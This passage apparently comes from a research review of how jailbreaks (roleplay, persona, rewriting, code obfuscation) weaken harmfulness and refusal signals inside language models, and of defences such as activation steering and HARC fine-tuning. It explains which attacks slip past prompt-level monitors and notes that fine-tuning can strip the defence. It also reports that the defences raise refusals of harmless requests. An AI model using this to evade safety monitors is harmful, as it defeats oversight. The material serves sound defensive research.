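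For each model and roleplay prompt, the team kept the requests that the model refused without roleplay, and separated those it still refused from those it no longer refused. They computed the harmful-minus-harmless contrast without roleplay, r, and with roleplay, δ. Their score measures how much of the original contrast remains along its original direction:

score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast along r is as strong as before, and 0 means none of it is left. For example, if r is (10, 0), the score is 0.8 when δ is (8, 3) and 0.1 when δ is (1, 2).

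The team computed this score at two places, each with its own r. "Harmfulness retention" uses the average activation over the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" uses the average over the template tokens that introduce the answer. The values below are averages over the last quarter of the layers and the available roleplay prompts:

| Benchmark and model | Refusals without → with roleplay | Retention at the request, refusal lost | Transfer to the answer's start, refusal lost | Transfer to the answer's start, refusal kept |
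|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% → 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% → 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% → 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3 14B | 99.4% → 0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | no such requests |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% → 10.4% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma 2 9B | 41.0% → 5.9% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
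| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5% → 4.8% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3 14B | 69.8% → 0% | 0.88 | 0.09 | no such requests |

When roleplay stopped the model from refusing, at least three-quarters of the contrast remained at the request, but at most a quarter remained at the start of the answer. The contrast at the request was similar whether or not the model still refused. In Llama on AdvBench, for example, it was 0.80 when the model stopped refusing and 0.83 when it still refused. The contrast at the start of the answer was consistently stronger when the model still refused, so it was a much better indicator of whether the model refused.

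Some groups were very small. For one roleplay prompt, Llama stopped refusing 453 AdvBench requests and still refused only four. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a common reference contrast and excluded the smallest groups. The difference at the start of the answer was still 0.22 to 0.45.

They also checked whether the contrast had shrunk or changed direction. In Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81 with the original. At the start of the answer, it had shrunk to 29% of its length and turned further, with a cosine of 0.47. Shrinkage distinguished lost refusals from surviving ones more consistently than the change in direction did, and this difference appeared in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and roleplay prompt that had both lost and surviving refusals.

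### Possible explanations for the weaker contrast

Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the harm contrast and refusal a "safety relay", and its weakening "attenuation". They do not claim to have identified a mechanism that carries the signal from one to the other.

Some of the pattern follows from the order of the text, because text after the request in a jailbreak prompt cannot change the activations at the request. The template tokens come after all the prompt's text, so their activations can reflect everything in it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a probe's harm readings stayed at 0.91 to 0.98 under an attack that changes only the start of the answer, which comes after the prompt and so cannot affect its activations.

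The two conditions also differed in the system prompt. Llama and Qwen received a short system message only in the condition without roleplay. This difference cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and gave similar results.

The refusal labels are less reliable than they appear in the table. The team identified refusals in three of the models by matching phrases, which gave Gemma a refusal rate of 52.7% on AdvBench without roleplay. When language-model judges assessed separate replies to 257 AdvBench requests, the rate was 98.8%. The models still seem to have complied under roleplay, since the judges found harmful help in 68% to 97% of replies, depending on the model and benchmark. When the team limited Qwen3's results to replies with harmful help, the contrast at the start of the answer hardly changed.

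Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference. On AdvBench, it gave harmful help in 91.6% of cases with reasoning on and 97.4% with reasoning off. On HarmBench, the rate was about 89% either way.

### Restoring refusal and its cost

To test whether activations at the start of the answer affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added back the missing contrast at one layer:

x′ = x + α(r − δ)

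At α = 1, this restores the average harmful-minus-harmless contrast to its level without roleplay. With the best layer and strength for each roleplay prompt, Llama again refused all the requests it had stopped refusing. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 0.2 to 100 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

These are best-case figures, because the team computed the edits and chose the settings on the same requests. The edits usually worked best at strengths of 1.5 to 3, which pushed the contrast beyond its normal level. The team added the correction only to harmful requests, so this experiment doesn't show whether it would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

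A second set of edits included that check. These edits reversed the average change caused by one part of a roleplay prompt. The team chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on another, although most of the test requests had appeared in earlier analyses. The edits raised refusals of harmful requests by up to 59.2 percentage points in Llama and 79.9 in Gemma, but one type of edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

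It is hard to judge from these figures how much the edits harm replies to harmless requests, because roleplay had already damaged many of those replies. With one prompt in Gemma, 82% of the replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant without an edit. An edit raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 100%, but it also raised the share of replies with useful help from 9.3% to 43.4%, since a refusal can include a helpful alternative.

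The edited models refused both harmful and harmless requests, which looks more like the effect of adding a general refusal signal, as when Zhao and colleagues added their refusal direction to ordinary requests. If the edits had restored the influence of harm on refusal, the models should have refused the harmful requests and still answered the harmless ones.

More targeted edits in Llama replaced the outputs of three attention heads in a single layer with those the heads produced for the same request when one part of the roleplay was missing. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. The selected heads therefore influence compliance, but the experiment didn't show that they carry the harm contrast from the request to the answer.

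### Whether a persisting signal is recognition

A difference in average activations shows only that harmful and harmless requests still differ inside the model. It doesn't establish that the model has judged the request to be harmful, which is what "recognition" suggests.

Vocabulary alone can produce such a difference, as it probably did in the untrained Olmo 3. The words that distinguish matched requests remain in the roleplay, so harmfulness retention would be almost exactly 1 at the input to the first layer. The retention of 0.75 to 0.88 in late layers could therefore come partly from vocabulary. Measuring retention in an untrained copy of the model would provide a baseline.

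A weak contrast at the start of the answer does not prove that the harm information is gone, because the spread within each group may have shrunk too. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that the size of their contrast does not measure how much harm information can still be recovered.

Mishra and colleagues compared probes at the last request token with classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are a separate model's numerical summaries of the text. With the same training examples, the two detected harm about equally well, so the activations may contain little more information about harm than the text itself. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't judge harm, because a correct judgement would also depend on the text.

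The best evidence that the harmfulness direction contributes to a judgement of harm is still the reply-inversion task, where steering along that direction changed the model's answer about whether an ordinary request could cause harm. Researchers could test whether this also holds under jailbreaks by asking a model the same question about a request inside a successful jailbreak, then repeating the question with the harmfulness direction ablated. If the model answered that the request could cause harm, but stopped saying so after the ablation, the harmfulness signal that persists through the jailbreak would be contributing to a judgement. A correct answer without ablation would not show this, because the question might prompt the model to assess the request anew.

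Models' written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Haiming Qin and colleagues on roleplay jailbreaks in which models acknowledged safety risks in their reasoning but complied anyway. Such acknowledgment is closer to recognition in the everyday sense, although written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

### No results by harm category

None of these studies breaks down its jailbreak results by harm category. Zhao and colleagues report their scores by type of attack, Mishra and colleagues by type of rewording, and Chowdhury and colleagues by model, benchmark and roleplay prompt. These studies therefore don't show whether jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal equally intact for weapons, cyber offences, sexual content, self-harm and hate.

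The averages could hide large differences between requests. If all the requests started with an equally strong contrast, and nine-tenths kept 0.85 of it while the rest kept only 0.15, the overall figure would still be 0.78. The matched requests that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote would allow a breakdown by category, but each category would need its own reference contrast. Otherwise, a category could score low only because its direction differs from the average one.

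## Jailbreaks that suppress harm recognition

Some jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal itself, so a monitor that reads this signal from the prompt would miss them. *HARC* (Chua et al.) compared three types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Persona framing tells the model to play a character without rules. In semantic rewriting, a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target model answers. Code obfuscation presents the request as a programming task.

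### Three attacks on one plane

Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the usual two tokens, using 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then plotted successful jailbreak prompts by how far the activations lay along each direction. Their main results come from layer 27 of Llama, which has 32 layers:

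| Type of prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high |
| Harmless request | low | low |
| Persona framing | high | low |
| Semantic rewriting | below zero | active |
| Code obfuscation | low | low |

The persona framing result agrees with the roleplay experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues. The harmfulness reading under rewriting and code obfuscation, however, was no higher than for harmless requests.

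The evidence on rewriting is less clear for Qwen. In one appendix, the rewritten prompts have moderate to high values on both directions, but according to another, rewriting pushed harmfulness below zero in both models. Code-obfuscated prompts overlapped with harmless ones in both models.

Differences in how the prompts end might explain part of the pattern. In Llama, rewriting lowered the harmfulness reading at nearly every layer, most strongly in the first and last few. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-related text, but this doesn't easily explain the drop in the first few layers, where an activation still mostly reflects its own token. The final-token effect that Chang and colleagues found could explain that drop. A persona prompt often contains the original request word for word, so if the request comes last, the prompt ends in the same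 token as the original. Rewritten requests and blocks of code usually end differently. Applying Chang and colleagues' correction for the final token would show how much of the difference between attacks remains.

### Why the choice of layer matters

In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap at layer 12, where their cosine similarity is close to its peak, but they are nearly orthogonal by layer 27. A low refusal reading may therefore partly reflect low harmfulness at layer 12, but this is much less likely at layer 27.

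Suppose the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 12 were both (1, 0), with harmfulness measured at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. A persona prompt with activations of (4, 0) and (1, 0) at those two tokens would have a harmfulness reading of 4 and a refusal reading of 1. These readings could come from one signal that weakens between the two tokens, even though they would look like two signals. If the refusal direction were (0, 1) instead, the activation for a plain harmful request would have to gain a component along the second dimension before the model refused. The persona prompt's activation lacks that component, however strong its harmfulness signal is.

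As with Zhao and colleagues' directions, the right angle between harmfulness and refusal could come from the difference in token position. To address this, Chua and colleagues recomputed both directions from the tokens of the model's answers. In Llama at layer 27, the two harmfulness directions aligned with each other, as did the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. The separation there seems to depend more on the concept than on the token position.

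In Qwen, by contrast, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.31 at layer 27, while the harmfulness and refusal directions from the answer had a cosine similarity of 0.69. The similarity between directions in this model therefore depended more on where the team read them than on which concept they were meant to represent.

### Why rewriting works while refusal is active

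If the refusal signal is active for a rewritten request, the model should refuse it. Chua and colleagues' result for rewriting in Llama doesn't fit their description of successful attacks as suppressing refusal while the model processes the prompt.

The attack's search method might explain the result. The attacking model stops once the target answers, so it may tend to find prompts that the target only barely accepts. Suppose harmless requests have a refusal reading of 0, plain harmful ones have a reading of 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. A rewritten request with a reading of 5 would look active on the plot, but the model would still answer it.

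The refusal direction might also encode topic, so a rewritten request about crime could have a high reading for that reason alone. The team made models answer plain harmful requests by ablating this direction, which is evidence that it affects refusal, but this doesn't show that every high reading represents a tendency to refuse.

Comparing successful and failed rewrites of the same request would help distinguish these explanations. If successful rewrites had consistently lower refusal readings, a threshold would be the more likely explanation. If the readings were the same, this direction would not determine whether the model refuses rewritten requests.

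### Whether a rewritten request is still plainly harmful

Persuasion attacks also reword the request, yet Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, flagged 75% of persuasion prompts in Qwen2. This seems to conflict with the low harmfulness of rewritten requests in Llama. Differences between the models may explain much of the gap, since one of the two accounts of Qwen2.5 in *HARC* also reports fairly high harmfulness for rewritten requests. The 75% figure may also overstate recognition, because Latent Guard often flags harmless requests that are disguised in similar ways. Chua and colleagues did not plot persuasion prompts, so there is no direct comparison within one model.

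The attacks may also change the request to different degrees. A persuasion prompt can add a reason for asking and leave the harmful aim explicit, while repeated rewriting can remove the explicit aim or make the request milder. A low harmfulness reading would then be partly correct.

Results from a separate safety filter give some support for this explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) applied OpenAI's moderation filter to jailbreak prompts for four models and scored the harmfulness of the replies, counting blocked prompts as safe. The filter reduced the average harm score by 46% to 64% on a mixture of 12 attacks, but by only 22% to 27% on repeatedly rewritten prompts. The rewritten requests were therefore hard to recognise even for a system outside the target model. But the filter may be poor at detecting indirect requests,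 so this does not establish that the requests had become less harmful.

The replies give mixed evidence on whether the rewritten requests were still harmful. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reply against the original harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means related content that does not fully serve the harmful purpose and 4 means explicitly prohibited content. Replies to rewritten requests averaged about 2.9 in Llama and 4.0 in Qwen. Many of Llama's replies may therefore have been fairly mild, although the average also includes failed attacks. Human raters could settle the question by judging the rewritten requests without seeing the originals. A low harmfulness reading would count as a failure of recognition only if the raters still considered the request harmful.

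### Earlier evidence of harmfulness suppression

The idea that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model predates this comparison. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) examined 25 types of jailbreak in four models and found a weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the request. The expanded version (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) covers 26 types and seven models.

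Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from matched pairs of harmful and harmless questions. They made the pairs by asking ChatGPT to turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure. In most models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction, but the reduction was much smaller in MPT 7B.

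Jailbreaks that reduced represented harmfulness more were not consistently more successful. Prompts that hid the request among distracting tasks or asked for a poem caused the largest reductions, but they were not the most successful. One persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small reduction.

The attacks with reduced harmfulness included several personas, whereas Chua and colleagues found that persona framing left harmfulness intact. The results may differ because of where harmfulness was measured. Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the instruction, and acknowledged that Arditi and colleagues had linked activations at the end-of-instruction markers to refusal. When Ball and colleagues instead used a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. Some of the reduction they first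 measured may therefore have been in refusal rather than harmfulness.

They also tested whether reversing an attack's effect on the activations restored refusal. For each type of attack, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the jailbreak, then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. In a second test, they removed the harmfulness component from the vector first. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked:

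| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In every model except MPT, the vectors were much less effective without the harmfulness component, though still more effective than random vectors. Ball and colleagues concluded that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism of jailbreaks but not the only one.

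This test gives limited support for a shared cause. Most of the jailbreak vectors pointed away from harmfulness, so subtracting one strengthens the model's representation of harmfulness, which can make the model refuse even harmless requests. Subtracting a vector could therefore stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

The same point may explain an apparent conflict with *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), which reports that probes for jailbreak success did not transfer reliably between families of attack. Different attacks could make a model comply through different mechanisms, even though the same push towards refusal stops many of them.

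### Sparse features that jailbreaks silence

Assogba and colleagues looked for smaller changes that a single direction could miss. They took 2,020 pairs of prompts, each with a plain harmful request and the same request inside one of five jailbreak templates. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare features on the request's tokens with and without the template, then ranked the features by how consistently they changed.

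In Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 highest-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and only six were active there on any example. These attacks seem to work partly by suppressing features that are active on the plain request, rather than by activating new ones.

Whether the suppressed features represent harm is less clear. The top feature responds to text about legal limits on speech and assembly, and its average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7. But the descriptions of other features mention musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. Some features might depend on where the request appears, since a plain request comes near the start of the prompt and a jailbreak template can put hundreds of words before it. Placing the same request after a long harmless passage would test this. Placing a harmless request inside the jailbreak template would show whether the template suppresses the features even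 when the request is harmless.

Restoring the features made the models safer, even under the rewriting attack, which the team had not used to select the features. In Llama, the safety score rose from 0.17 to 0.32 when the team allowed no measure of general ability to fall by more than 10 percentage points, and to 0.67 when they allowed drops of up to 25 points. Effective protection often required changing tens or hundreds of features. The features therefore influence compliance, but restoring them could work by making the models more likely to refuse in general rather than by helping them recognize harm again.

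### Harm recognition during the answer

A model can fail to recognise a harmful request and still recognise its own answer as harmful. To test this, Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer. The harmful answers came from models with the refusal direction ablated, since the unaltered models would have refused. The team then computed:

harmfulness during the answer = average for harmful answers − average for harmless answers

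refusal during the answer = average for refusals − average for harmful answers

With persona framing and rewriting, both signals became strong during the answer, and the activations clustered with those for ordinary harmful prompts. With code obfuscation, the signals were weaker but still distinct from those for harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, but too late to change its answer.

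The team computed the directions from an average over 32 tokens but plotted each type of prompt at the token where its harmfulness signal peaked, so the plot doesn't show whether the signal appeared before or after the model began writing harmful content. Plotting the signal at every token, and marking where harmful details first appear, would show how much time a monitor has to interrupt the answer.

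The difference between harmful and harmless answers could partly reflect vocabulary, as with requests, so matched harmless answers would be a better comparison. The returning refusal signal is especially hard to interpret in Qwen because the harmfulness and refusal directions for answers have a cosine of 0.69. An activation that moves 10 units along the first also moves 6.9 units along the second.

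### Training both signals to rise together

The defence proposed by Chua and colleagues, also called HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. If p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the last prompt token and the refusal direction, the penalty for a harmful request is:

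penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

For example, a request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = −0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, so training raises only its refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either cosine. The team also used this kind of penalty during the answer and trained the model to write refusals to harmful requests. They added a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

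The formula adds separate penalties for the two signals and has no term linking them. They rise together because every harmful training example requires both.

The team evaluated the defence on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench for each type of attack. Although they call the result an attack success rate, it is the average GPT-4o rating rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1:

| Type of attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
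|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |

The average fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Both models also kept their general abilities and, on average across two tests, refused fewer harmless requests than before.

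The penalties on the two signals account for only part of this improvement. Without them, refusal training with the term for harmless answers reduced the average on three of the attack types from 0.492 to 0.233 in Llama and from 0.631 to 0.400 in Qwen. The full method reduced it to 0.120 in Llama and 0.173 in Qwen. Using the penalties at both the prompt and the answer gave no more protection than using them at the prompt alone, which is surprising if recognizing harm during the answer gives a model an important second chance to refuse.

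Code obfuscation remained the hardest attack to stop. This may simply be because the model trained on ordinary harmful requests, and what it learned didn't carry over to code. Chua and colleagues instead argue that obfuscated prompts produce activations nearly at right angles to both directions, which leaves the training almost nothing to amplify. But a cosine penalty has its strongest effect at right angles, because its gradient for an activation of a given length is proportional to the sine of the angle. Chua and colleagues' suggestion of including obfuscated prompts when computing the directions might still help.

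The defence increased refusals of harmless requests more in larger models. On harmless CoCoNot requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen2.5 72B and from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker with access to the weights could undo the defence in Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. The team did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

### Whether an attack hides some harms better than others

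*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one jailbreak strategy might work for requests about violence but not for requests about cyberattacks. It therefore explains each successful jailbreak separately, by finding a small set of changes to the model's representations that makes the model refuse. *HARC* pools all its harmful requests, so it does not test whether an attack's effect depends on the harm category.

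Code obfuscation may well affect some harm categories more than others. A malware request may look ordinary inside a programming task, while a request about self-harm would be out of place there. Comparing harmfulness readings across JailbreakBench's ten categories under each attack could test this, although ten requests per category would give only rough estimates. The comparison would also need the plain version of each request as a baseline.
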